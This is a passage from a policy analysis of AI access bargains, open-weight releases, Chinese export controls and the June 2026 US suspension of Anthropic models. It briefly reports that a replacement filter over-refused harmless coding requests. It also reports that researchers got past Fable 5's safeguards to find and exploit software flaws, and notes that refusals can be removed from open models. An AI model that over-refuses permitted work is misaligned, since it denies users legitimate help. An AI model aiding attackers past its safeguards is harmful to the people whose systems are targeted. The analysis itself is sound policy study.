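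Suppose the first three developers withhold their models, and better protection pushes the fourth from five months behind to eight. The lag of the best open model rises only to seven months, because the fifth developer, which is seven months behind, now has the best one. The leaders would have to slow both developers to increase the lag further. An access bargain could make this harder, since every ministry with an account would be another possible route for copying the model. The provider could watch for unusual use, but stricter monitoring would make hosted access less attractive to the states it was trying to recruit.

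When a holdout wants revenue, hosting companies are a more promising target. Before K3, they could simply download Moonshot's models and sell access to them. Interconnected points out that K3's licence changes the hosts' legal relationship with Moonshot and creates new risks from an American ban. The US government could forbid American hosts to make licence agreements with Moonshot, which would cut off some of Moonshot's income and leave business customers with fewer places to use the model.

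This is the closest equivalent to Montreal's trade ban, but it has a large gap because anyone who has already downloaded K3 can keep using it. Under the trade ban, a country that could not sell its chemicals lost the benefit of producing them. The threat would also have less effect on a developer that publishes mainly for prestige or to take business from its rivals.

The threat of a hosting ban would work only if members had enough of the hosting market, because customers could otherwise move to hosts in non-member states. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which reduces another group of industrial gases, offers a model. Its trade measure takes effect only after participation reaches a critical level (Barrett and others, Taipei Times, 2024). An AI agreement could likewise delay a hosting ban until states with most of the world's commercial AI computing had joined.

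The ban would also need to seem fair. Barrett argues that penalties are acceptable only against states that want the shared benefit without contributing to it, not against those that have no interest in it. A country that had never asked for the access bargain could reasonably object to losing an export market for its models. Members could follow the Montreal Protocol by exempting any non-member that obeyed the same rules and by helping poorer countries with the cost.

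### After a leak or a defection

Critics can object that even a perfectly enforced agreement could fail if one employee posted a model's weights on a public website. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it, whereas a factory that breaks the Montreal Protocol can still stop production the next year.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold weights. If six organisations each have an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking a leading model each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 17 per cent a year and 84 per cent over ten years. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a long agreement should plan for a leak, especially if weights go to licensed hosts in many countries.

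Leaks are also only one route to a substitute. If the routes are independent, Commey's model adds up their yearly rates:

*total rate = rate from rival releases + rate from distillation + rate from theft and leaks*

Suppose the rates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 a year. The total is 1, so a group waits a year on average for a substitute. Perfect security against theft and leaks would cut the total to 0.9 and lengthen the wait by only about six weeks. Ending rival releases would cut it to 0.4 and lengthen the wait to two and a half years. Preventing leaks therefore adds little to the bargain's leverage while strong open models keep appearing, but much more once they stop.

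A leak can't be undone, but the leverage lost to it can return. If the leading model leaks today, the best free model is level with the frontier. Six months later, members with access to newer models again have something that outsiders lack. In the example, if only the first three developers were withholding their models, the leak would affect the lag for five months, until the fourth published a model as good as the leaked one. If the first five were withholding theirs, the effect would last 12 months. A state with a ten-year agreement would have little reason to leave over one bad year, as long as the provider kept supplying better models.

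The danger from a leaked model may not fade in the same way. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. Defenders may eventually develop vaccines or other protection, but members cannot undo the leak by waiting. An agreement meant mainly to prevent such misuse therefore needs much stronger security than one meant to preserve leverage.

A developer that defects deliberately can defect again with each new model, so its releases could keep the lag short for years. The other members might want to retaliate by publishing their own best weights. That would punish the defector by taking away its users, but it would also destroy the members' remaining leverage and could release more dangerous abilities. The sixth term of the draft allows a smaller response, in which members release models as capable as the defector's and continue to withhold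 anything better. This could keep their developers competitive.

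## Whether China would restrain its own developers

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement that did not bind them would leave the best free substitutes available. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out that the Chinese government could stop these releases, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish. In October 2026 the government proposed rules that could give it a formal way to block later models.

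### The October draft

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部 2026) and its science ministry proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, and the controls take effect only when the ministries issue the final catalogue. Until then, companies must register in advance if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. Publishing weights is not named as one of these cases, though an open licence does permit foreign use.

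An annex sets the thresholds for large models. According to Rong (荣 2026), in the South Reviews magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. However, the controls exclude technology that is already public, so of these four models they would affect only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

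In *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Reporters' Questions*, published by CCTV News (央视新闻 2026), the ministry also explained how it would treat future releases. Companies that open-source AI technology would receive automatic licences almost as soon as they reported the export. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through APIs and apps without a licence. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installing it on a Chinese company's own foreign cloud, would receive automatic licences.

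This is milder than some options officials had considered. In July the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

The Chinese draft resembles the American diffusion rule of January 2025, which used the same training threshold and also did not restrict published models. But the American rule would have let a company publish any future model without asking permission, whereas the Chinese draft would require a licence. Officials now plan to grant that licence automatically, but they could later refuse it.

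Analysts disagree about what the draft means. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. The column's reading fits the proposed terms better. It also fits what developers were doing, since the weights of GLM-5.3 were public within a week of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

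Still, officials might be able to block a model without changing the rules again. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both, and GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on Firefox. If the ministry decided that a model fell under the ban, its developer probably could not rely on the promised automatic licence.

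Some of the draft has little to do with open models. Rong links it to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. The registration rules are aimed at deals like this, in which a foreign buyer gains control of unpublished technology.

### Xi's speech and four possible triggers

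Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Some observers took Xi's call to "encourage open source and openness" as a decision to support open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. Xi also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control.

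Webster traces this pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The words about open source also appeared in a 2017 government plan, before companies had large language models to publish. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft postpones much of that decision, since it provides for licences but promises to grant them automatically.

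Webster considers four things that might lead Beijing to stop open releases. Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to be the trigger, though many outsiders expect it to be. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace any attempt to organise with the help of an open model. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

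Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger for restraint. A Chinese open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese systems. If investigators traced a disaster to it, China might face the kind of blame it faced over Covid. But Webster doubts that a model's test scores alone would change officials' minds. An attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model, and China already considers itself vulnerable to American spying and sabotage.

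A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen or chemical weapon might also alarm the leadership. Officials could respond by stopping releases, or by requiring developers either to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. For an open model, refusals would be a weaker safeguard than removing the data, since users can remove the refusals.

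The last possibility is that an accident elsewhere prompts Beijing to act. Chinese developers are roughly six months behind American ones, so Beijing may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, leaving time to block the next Chinese release. This may explain why officials have been patient, but the plan is risky because it works only if the danger becomes apparent within those six months and the Americans disclose it. If criminals take a year to learn how to misuse a new ability, they will already have copies of a Chinese model that has it.

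Beijing might get earlier warning through a new channel. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a line for communicating about incidents, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. None of these measures, as Reuters describes them, limits the release of model weights.

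The October draft reflects one of Webster's four possibilities, the concern about cyberattacks, more clearly than the others. The ministry justified the AI controls mainly by the danger that malicious code, especially in the hands of non-state groups, could hit critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. It separately proposed banning exports of certain technologies for working with pathogens.

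### Companies that close and reopen their models

Chinese companies sometimes stop publishing model weights without any order from Beijing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a dispute inside Alibaba that Chinese media reported in January 2026. The technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. Alibaba had sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API and later did the same with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial, since Alibaba has the computers to serve customers itself and can sell them other cloud services. Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

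Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 persuaded its managers that these could make the company famous and still bring in paying customers. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout.

These changes make a company's release policy a poor guide to what the government intends. Negotiators could also end up making concessions for a promise that changes nothing. In the spring of 2026, Beijing could have promised that Alibaba would not publish its best model, but this would have required no change because Alibaba was already keeping that model to itself. A commitment is worth concessions only if it still binds when the company's commercial interests change.

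Equal restraint could also hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to release its models openly to enter the American market at all, because people there "just don't accept your API". A Chinese developer that stopped doing so might lose many of its foreign users, while an American one could still sell hosted access in most of the world. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for something in return.

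### What China gains from publication

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights suit a country short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. China's biggest technology companies put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, while the four biggest American ones put in $350 billion or more. By publishing its models, China lets developers around the world help improve them.

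Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the model, and lets Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces run it offline on confidential data. A domestic hosted service would keep that data in China, but its owner could still cut off their access.

These domestic benefits do not require worldwide publication. Moonshot could give its weights to Huawei and selected banks under contract without publishing them. This would be less convenient, and each additional holder could leak the weights, but it would preserve much of the security value that Cheung and Wang attribute to open weights. Beijing could therefore restrict foreign releases without depriving its own institutions of the models.

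The benefits to China that depend on publishing models come mostly from abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. China would lose some of this influence if it closed its best models, although it could keep publishing weaker ones.

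China has also begun to build an organisation around access to AI. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and promises to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with models in place of loans. But they note that China has already given away the benefits, since any country can download its models without joining.

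Open release weakens China's offer to other governments in the same way that it weakens an American access bargain. The Commerce Ministry has promised easier technology exports among members of China's Shanghai-based organisation, and that promise would be more valuable if non-members could not download the same models. Beijing might therefore want some restraint for its own purposes. But it would have no obvious reason to make an American offer more attractive, and its organisation could become a rival source of access. A government that received a good Chinese model through the organisation, with few duties attached, would have little reason to accept inspections in return for an American one.

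### Biological and cyber misuse

China has a stronger reason to cooperate on models that could endanger China itself. Some Chinese scholars already propose limits on open release. Huang Li wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone learn to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find security flaws in computer systems. Applied literally, the security-flaw criterion would cover most of today's strongest models.

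Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control for open-source technology at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public. Cheung and Wang take this as a sign that the government is moving towards such a system, though the levels are not law.

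A senior engineer at Z.ai gave a reason to doubt that publishing models does China much harm. The engineer argued that most people cannot run the largest models at a scale that would threaten the country, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. This is a fair point about large states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can rent computing power and may not need much of it, since GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost little.

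Even if both governments wanted to withhold dangerous models, they would first have to identify them. The Wire China article warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and a model that passes a badly designed test will spread worldwide. The United States and China could work on better tests together without first settling who may sell access to whom. An agreement to withhold dangerous models would reduce the danger from misuse, but Chinese developers could still publish the fairly harmless models that most ministries want, and those are the models that weaken an access bargain.

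### A restriction without a treaty

China could also restrict its developers without promising anything to other governments. That would immediately make an American access offer more valuable. In the earlier example, access is worth 100 to a state. If Beijing blocks the release of an open model worth 85, and the next best open model is worth 60, the state gains 40 from joining the bargain instead of 15.

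The state still has to judge how long the restriction will last. Suppose that Beijing lifts it at a constant yearly rate *r* and does not restore it. Over an agreement lasting *T* years, the state's average gain from access is:

*average yearly gain = 15 + 25 × (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>) ÷ rT*

If the state expects the restriction to last five years on average, *r* is 0.2, and a ten-year agreement is worth about 26 a year to it. It will sign if the burden of its obligations is 20 a year, but not if it is 30. The state would need to expect the restriction to last about two years to accept a burden of 20, and about nine years to accept 30. A Chinese policy that Beijing can reverse at will might therefore support a bargain with light obligations, but probably not one that required states to give up an AI programme.

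The October draft gives little such assurance. The ministry says it will keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced. The top-ten test would also stop covering a model once ten better ones exist, without any decision by officials.

A national restriction could also leave other sources of Chinese AI available. Under the draft, a foreign ministry could still buy hosted access to a restricted model from its Chinese developer. Beijing could also license weights privately to friendly governments. Either could substitute for American access, even if no Chinese company released another strong open model.

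An agreed commitment could close some of these gaps. China might promise not to supply restricted weights to states that refuse the common safety rules, and to give a year's notice before leaving the agreement. It would presumably want the United States to accept the same limits, and perhaps to allow it more chips or give Chinese hosted services fair access to foreign markets. Rong describes the new export controls as a bargaining chip for China in negotiations over international AI rules. If Beijing sees them that way, it has a reason to wait for an offer before giving them up or making them permanent.

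If China stopped its developers from releasing open models, American restraint would also matter more, because a model released by Meta could then become the best free substitute for the Chinese ones. Beijing would be unlikely to keep the restriction for long if its developers' foreign users were moving to American open models.

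## Whether recipients can rely on access that can be withdrawn

If American and Chinese developers both stopped publishing strong models, states in an access bargain would depend on hosted models that somebody else could switch off. They would already have accepted inspections or limits on their own AI programmes, and would have to trust the provider to maintain their access.

### The hold-up problem

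Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party to a deal gives up its alternatives and the other then demands better terms. A power company that builds a plant beside a single coal mine runs this risk, because the mine's owner can raise the price once the plant is built.

In the earlier example, access is worth 100 a year to a state, its obligations cost 20, and the best free model is worth 60. By joining, the state gets 80 instead of 60. It then closes its own AI programme, rebuilds its software around the provider's model and loses the engineers who knew how to run open ones. Suppose that leaving would now give it only 30. The most that the provider can demand before the state leaves is:

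*highest burden = value of access − value of the alternative after joining*

This comes to 70, so the provider could add 50 in fees, inspections or diplomatic demands to the 20 the state agreed to. The state would end up with barely more than 30, half what it would have had by staying out. A government that expects this will refuse to sign, even if the original terms suit both sides.

Holding back open models makes losing access a worse problem, because members have less to fall back on. Once others have signed, the provider may be tempted to publish its model, but it could also withdraw access. Members have some protection, because a provider that exploited one of them would alarm the rest. But a provider might also stop supplying a model for reasons unrelated to the recipients, as the United States did in June 2026.

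### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. That evening it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its other models remained available.

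A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not publish the letter. It had often used such private letters to stop sales to particular Chinese chip buyers, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

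Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

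On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the outage at 18 days.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but wrongly stopped more harmless coding requests. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly different service, on terms they had no part in negotiating.

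OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder form of the same problem. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* and objected to making such a process the long-term default. About 20 organisations got the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

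The public launch followed on 9 July, after more government testing. A White House official told Axios that companies need no permission to release a model and that any testing is voluntary (*Scoop*, 2026). Whether the testing was voluntary or required made little difference to a foreign ministry waiting for the model. The ministry also could not have appealed a delay that was officially the company's own choice.

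### Reactions abroad

Many European politicians described the Anthropic order as proof of an American "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns complained of hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly losing Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

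The G7 leaders, meeting in France that week, discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to leading American models, as Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

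The European Union then sought a promise of access while negotiating to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, also asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise. The EU still joined in late June, which suggests that a state may accept an unreliable supplier when the agreement offers other things it wants.

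Companies saw the shutdown as an opportunity, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, had designed its system Fugu specifically to get around access restrictions, and reported that it could match Mythos and Fable by coordinating several other models. Some European researchers wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

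Not everyone in Europe accepted the "kill switch" label. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Reiners calls it a knee-jerk response to a security report, made with the only tool the administration had. The evidence supports them, since the order also hurt American users and a large American company, and the government asked foreign states for nothing in return for lifting it. The episode was therefore an interruption rather than a hold-up, although a hospital that loses a model has the same problem either way.

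An earlier case came closer to what European governments fear. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) recounts that Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. Microsoft later corrected this, after reports that it had warned the court it would lose service unless it cut Khan off.

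### Owning a weaker model

Critics of closed models conclude that a weaker model a state owns can be worth more to it than a stronger one that someone else can withdraw. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not commit to technology that an official in Washington can turn off.

Whether they are right depends on how likely a cutoff is and how much damage it does. Suppose that a state can either join the bargain or run an open model worth 60. If it joins and loses access for a year, it falls back on an alternative worth 30 and still bears its obligations of 20. With a probability *p* of losing access in a given year, joining is worth:

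*80 − 70p*

This is more than 60 as long as *p* is below about 29 per cent. If a cutoff would also do damage worth 100, by halting tax collection or making hospital records unavailable, joining is worth 80 − 170*p* and the limit on *p* falls to about 12 per cent.

The June outage alone would not justify choosing the weaker model. It lasted eighteen days, about 5 per cent of a year, so a state would have lost at most 5 of the 100 that access was worth, and less if it switched to one of Anthropic's other models. The critics' case depends on the possibility of a longer cutoff, or one aimed at a particular country.

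A state can also use the hosted model for most of its work and keep an open one ready. Maintaining and testing the second system costs money, but it greatly reduces the damage from a cutoff. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects many countries to combine assured access to foreign models with some capacity of their own in this way.

### Why the provider needs the power to suspend access

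The reply to the critics is that the provider can't enforce the bargain if nobody can withdraw access. If a member secretly trains a banned model, the other members need to be able to take something away from that member.

Suppose a member saves 20 by ignoring its obligations for a year. If inspectors catch it, it loses access for the next year and has to meet its obligations to regain access. With a fallback worth 60, the suspension leaves it 40 worse off, so it expects to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. With a fallback worth 30, the suspension leaves it 70 worse off, and a 29 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. With a fallback worth 85, the suspension leaves it only 15 worse off, so it gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

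The same dependence that makes a member vulnerable to hold-up thus makes punishment effective. But enforcement only requires the power to suspend states that have broken the rules. Suspending compliant states adds nothing to deterrence and may weaken it, because a government that expects to lose access anyway has less reason to comply. The June order applied to allies and rivals alike, though none of them had broken an agreement.

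### Guarantees of supply

A good guarantee would protect members that comply but not those that cheat. The table compares five possible guarantees, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Guarantee | Could it keep a model running after an American order to stop? | Risk of spreading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed grounds for suspension, with arbitration | Only if the US government respects the ruling | None |
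| Several suppliers | Yes, if one is outside American control | None |
| Hosting in the recipient's territory | Only if the recipient controls the machines | Moderate, or high if the recipient controls them |
| Weights in escrow | Yes, once the recipient can use them | Low before release, high afterwards |
| An international reserve | Yes, for some months | Low to moderate |

Chavez makes the most detailed proposal for agreed grounds for suspension. Under this proposal, the United States could cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally have to give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, and try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service. Essential services such as health care would keep running. An order aimed at a model's abilities, like the one in June, would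 have to be no broader than needed to address the concern. The government could test these terms in its programme for exporting packages of American AI.

Arbitration would add an independent judgement on whether a member had broken the rules. A panel could not force an American company to defy its own government, but it could award compensation from money deposited in advance. It would have to rule quickly, since the June episode lasted less than three weeks.

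American law overrides any contract a company signs, which weakens such rules. Chavez points out that permanent statutes grant the powers to cut off access, while a promise to use them sparingly may rest only on an executive order that the next president can cancel. Chavez therefore wants Congress to write the limits into law eventually. Until then, a public promise at least makes a breach embarrassing. American officials have called their commitment to keep supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", provided the country meets the security terms.

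The United States once went further and removed its ability to interfere. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the feature that allowed this. The equivalent for AI would be to hand over the weights, which would also end the provider's power to punish a violation.

Using several suppliers protects a state only if the same event is unlikely to stop them all. If each of two suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. Two American suppliers are not independent, because the same government can restrict both, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. A second supplier from Europe or China would give better protection.

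A second supplier would also make it easier for a recipient to escape punishment. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required buyers to put all their nuclear activities under inspection, a condition India had never accepted. American supplies stopped, and France took over in the early 1980s without requiring inspection of all India's nuclear activities. This kept the power station running but removed the pressure on India. Suppliers in an AI bargain would need to agree to honour each other's suspensions when an independent panel had approved them.

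Austria has urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*. Moving the servers would not by itself prevent a cutoff, because an American company has to obey American orders wherever its machines are. Amazon goes further by having EU residents operate its European Sovereign Cloud, and Google offers systems that customers can disconnect completely from outside networks. A leading model on a disconnected system could keep running after an order to stop, but the recipient would then physically possess the weights. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs would make them harder to copy, though a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time might still manage it.

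Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. The nearest existing example is Microsoft's commitment to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft had to stop its service. An AI developer could deposit each new model with a neutral party, which would release it if an arbitration panel found that suspending access broke the agreement.

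Holding the model in escrow would discourage unjustified cutoffs, since a provider that made one would lose control of the model. But a single release could give the recipient a permanent copy and let it escape later enforcement. The escrow holder would also be a tempting target for thieves. Splitting the decryption key among five parties, any three of whom could unlock the model, would reduce the risk from one corrupt or careless holder. The American government would have to license the release in advance, since an unlicensed release might be an illegal export.

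The IAEA's uranium fuel bank in Kazakhstan avoids some of these problems. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. To buy from it, a state must have all its nuclear activities under safeguards and no unresolved questions about its compliance. The bank therefore insures states against political interruptions to their supply without helping those that break the rules, as an access bargain needs to do.

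But a reactor uses up its fuel, whereas a state that received weights could keep and copy them. An AI reserve should therefore provide hosted access from a site under international control rather than ship the model. It would also need to start much faster than a fuel reserve, because a hosted model can stop within minutes, while reactors usually refuel every year or two, which leaves time to arrange a replacement. And an order like the one in June would leave every member needing the reserve at once, so it would need either a great many chips or a rule that put hospitals and power grids first.

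If the provider stopped sending updates, a member could find a free model about as good as the one in the reserve within four to eight months, based on the lags measured in 2026. The reserve would need to last longer if restraint in releasing open models had slowed their progress.

States can also rely on being able to retaliate, for example by withholding critical minerals or access to a large market. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because providers will then look for other sources. Poor countries with little to withhold would need the formal guarantees most.

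An open model of moderate ability is a simpler safeguard. CNAS has proposed including carefully evaluated open-weight models in American export packages for countries worried about sovereignty, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026). If a member in the example maintained an open model worth 55, the provider could raise the member's total burden only to 45, instead of 70, before the member left. The member would still gain from the original terms and would still be worse off if it lost access. A provider that wants states to sign therefore has a reason to let them keep a fallback, as long as it is clearly worse than the model on offer.

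## Capability thresholds, delayed release and other partial rules

If members of an access bargain may keep an open model as a fallback, somebody has to decide how good that model can be. A rule could base the limit on a model's capabilities, training compute, age or the strength of its safeguards. To support a bargain, the rule has to keep hosted access clearly better than any downloadable model. It also has to keep working when a developer outside the agreement publishes a strong model, and it should not give sellers of hosted models lasting power over prices.

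### Fixed thresholds on dangerous abilities

Many developers already promise to hold back a model that could help cause a particular kind of disaster, at least until they have adequate safeguards. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how such a threshold works. Meta starts from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or huge financial losses. It works out how an attacker might use AI to cause it, then tests whether a model has the abilities the attacker would need.

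Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple challenges that each involve a single target, and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. One that solves 75 per cent or more in any category faces harder tests, and Meta treats it as high-risk until they are finished. It remains high-risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. Meta may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

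*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine developers defined dangerous levels of ability, and nine said when they would halt a planned release. Eleven promised to protect model weights from theft. Publishing those weights would defeat the purpose of protecting them, so these promises imply some restraint even where they do not mention open release.

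Most developers of leading open models had promised less. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are not among METR's twelve. Nvidia is, but its policy had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a release. Of the seven open developers in the earlier table, only Meta and Amazon had both. Developers can also change these policies at any time. Meta's framework had three names between December 2025 and October 2026.

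A threshold also needs a baseline for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quotes it, is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when another developer publishes a dangerous model. But OpenAI used a different baseline for its open model gpt-oss, released in 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks and released gpt-oss after concluding that the malicious version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

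This is a sensible way to judge one release, but the increases can add up over many. If a rule allows each new model to be 5 per cent more dangerous than the best existing one, ten releases can raise the danger by 63 per cent.

A danger threshold would still allow the fairly harmless models that weaken an access bargain, though fewer general-purpose models may count as harmless as they become more capable. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) rated the general assistant behind the Meta AI app high-risk without safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that it would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) also rated the next version high-risk. A rule that judged models without their safeguards would have withheld both, and many governments want models of this kind.

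Developers outside the agreement can still undermine the threshold. The Centre for Future Generations gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. An updated version of DeepSeek's open model R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though these did not measure that risk.

The threshold limits market power better than a general ban on open models, because competitors can give away any model below it. Above it, hosts have an advantage because they can respond to a high-risk rating by monitoring their users.

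### Thresholds on training compute

A government could instead restrict any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. Developers would know before training whether the rule applied, and inspectors could check a developer's claim against the chips it used. The rule would not apply to small developers. The American diffusion rule and China's October draft both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

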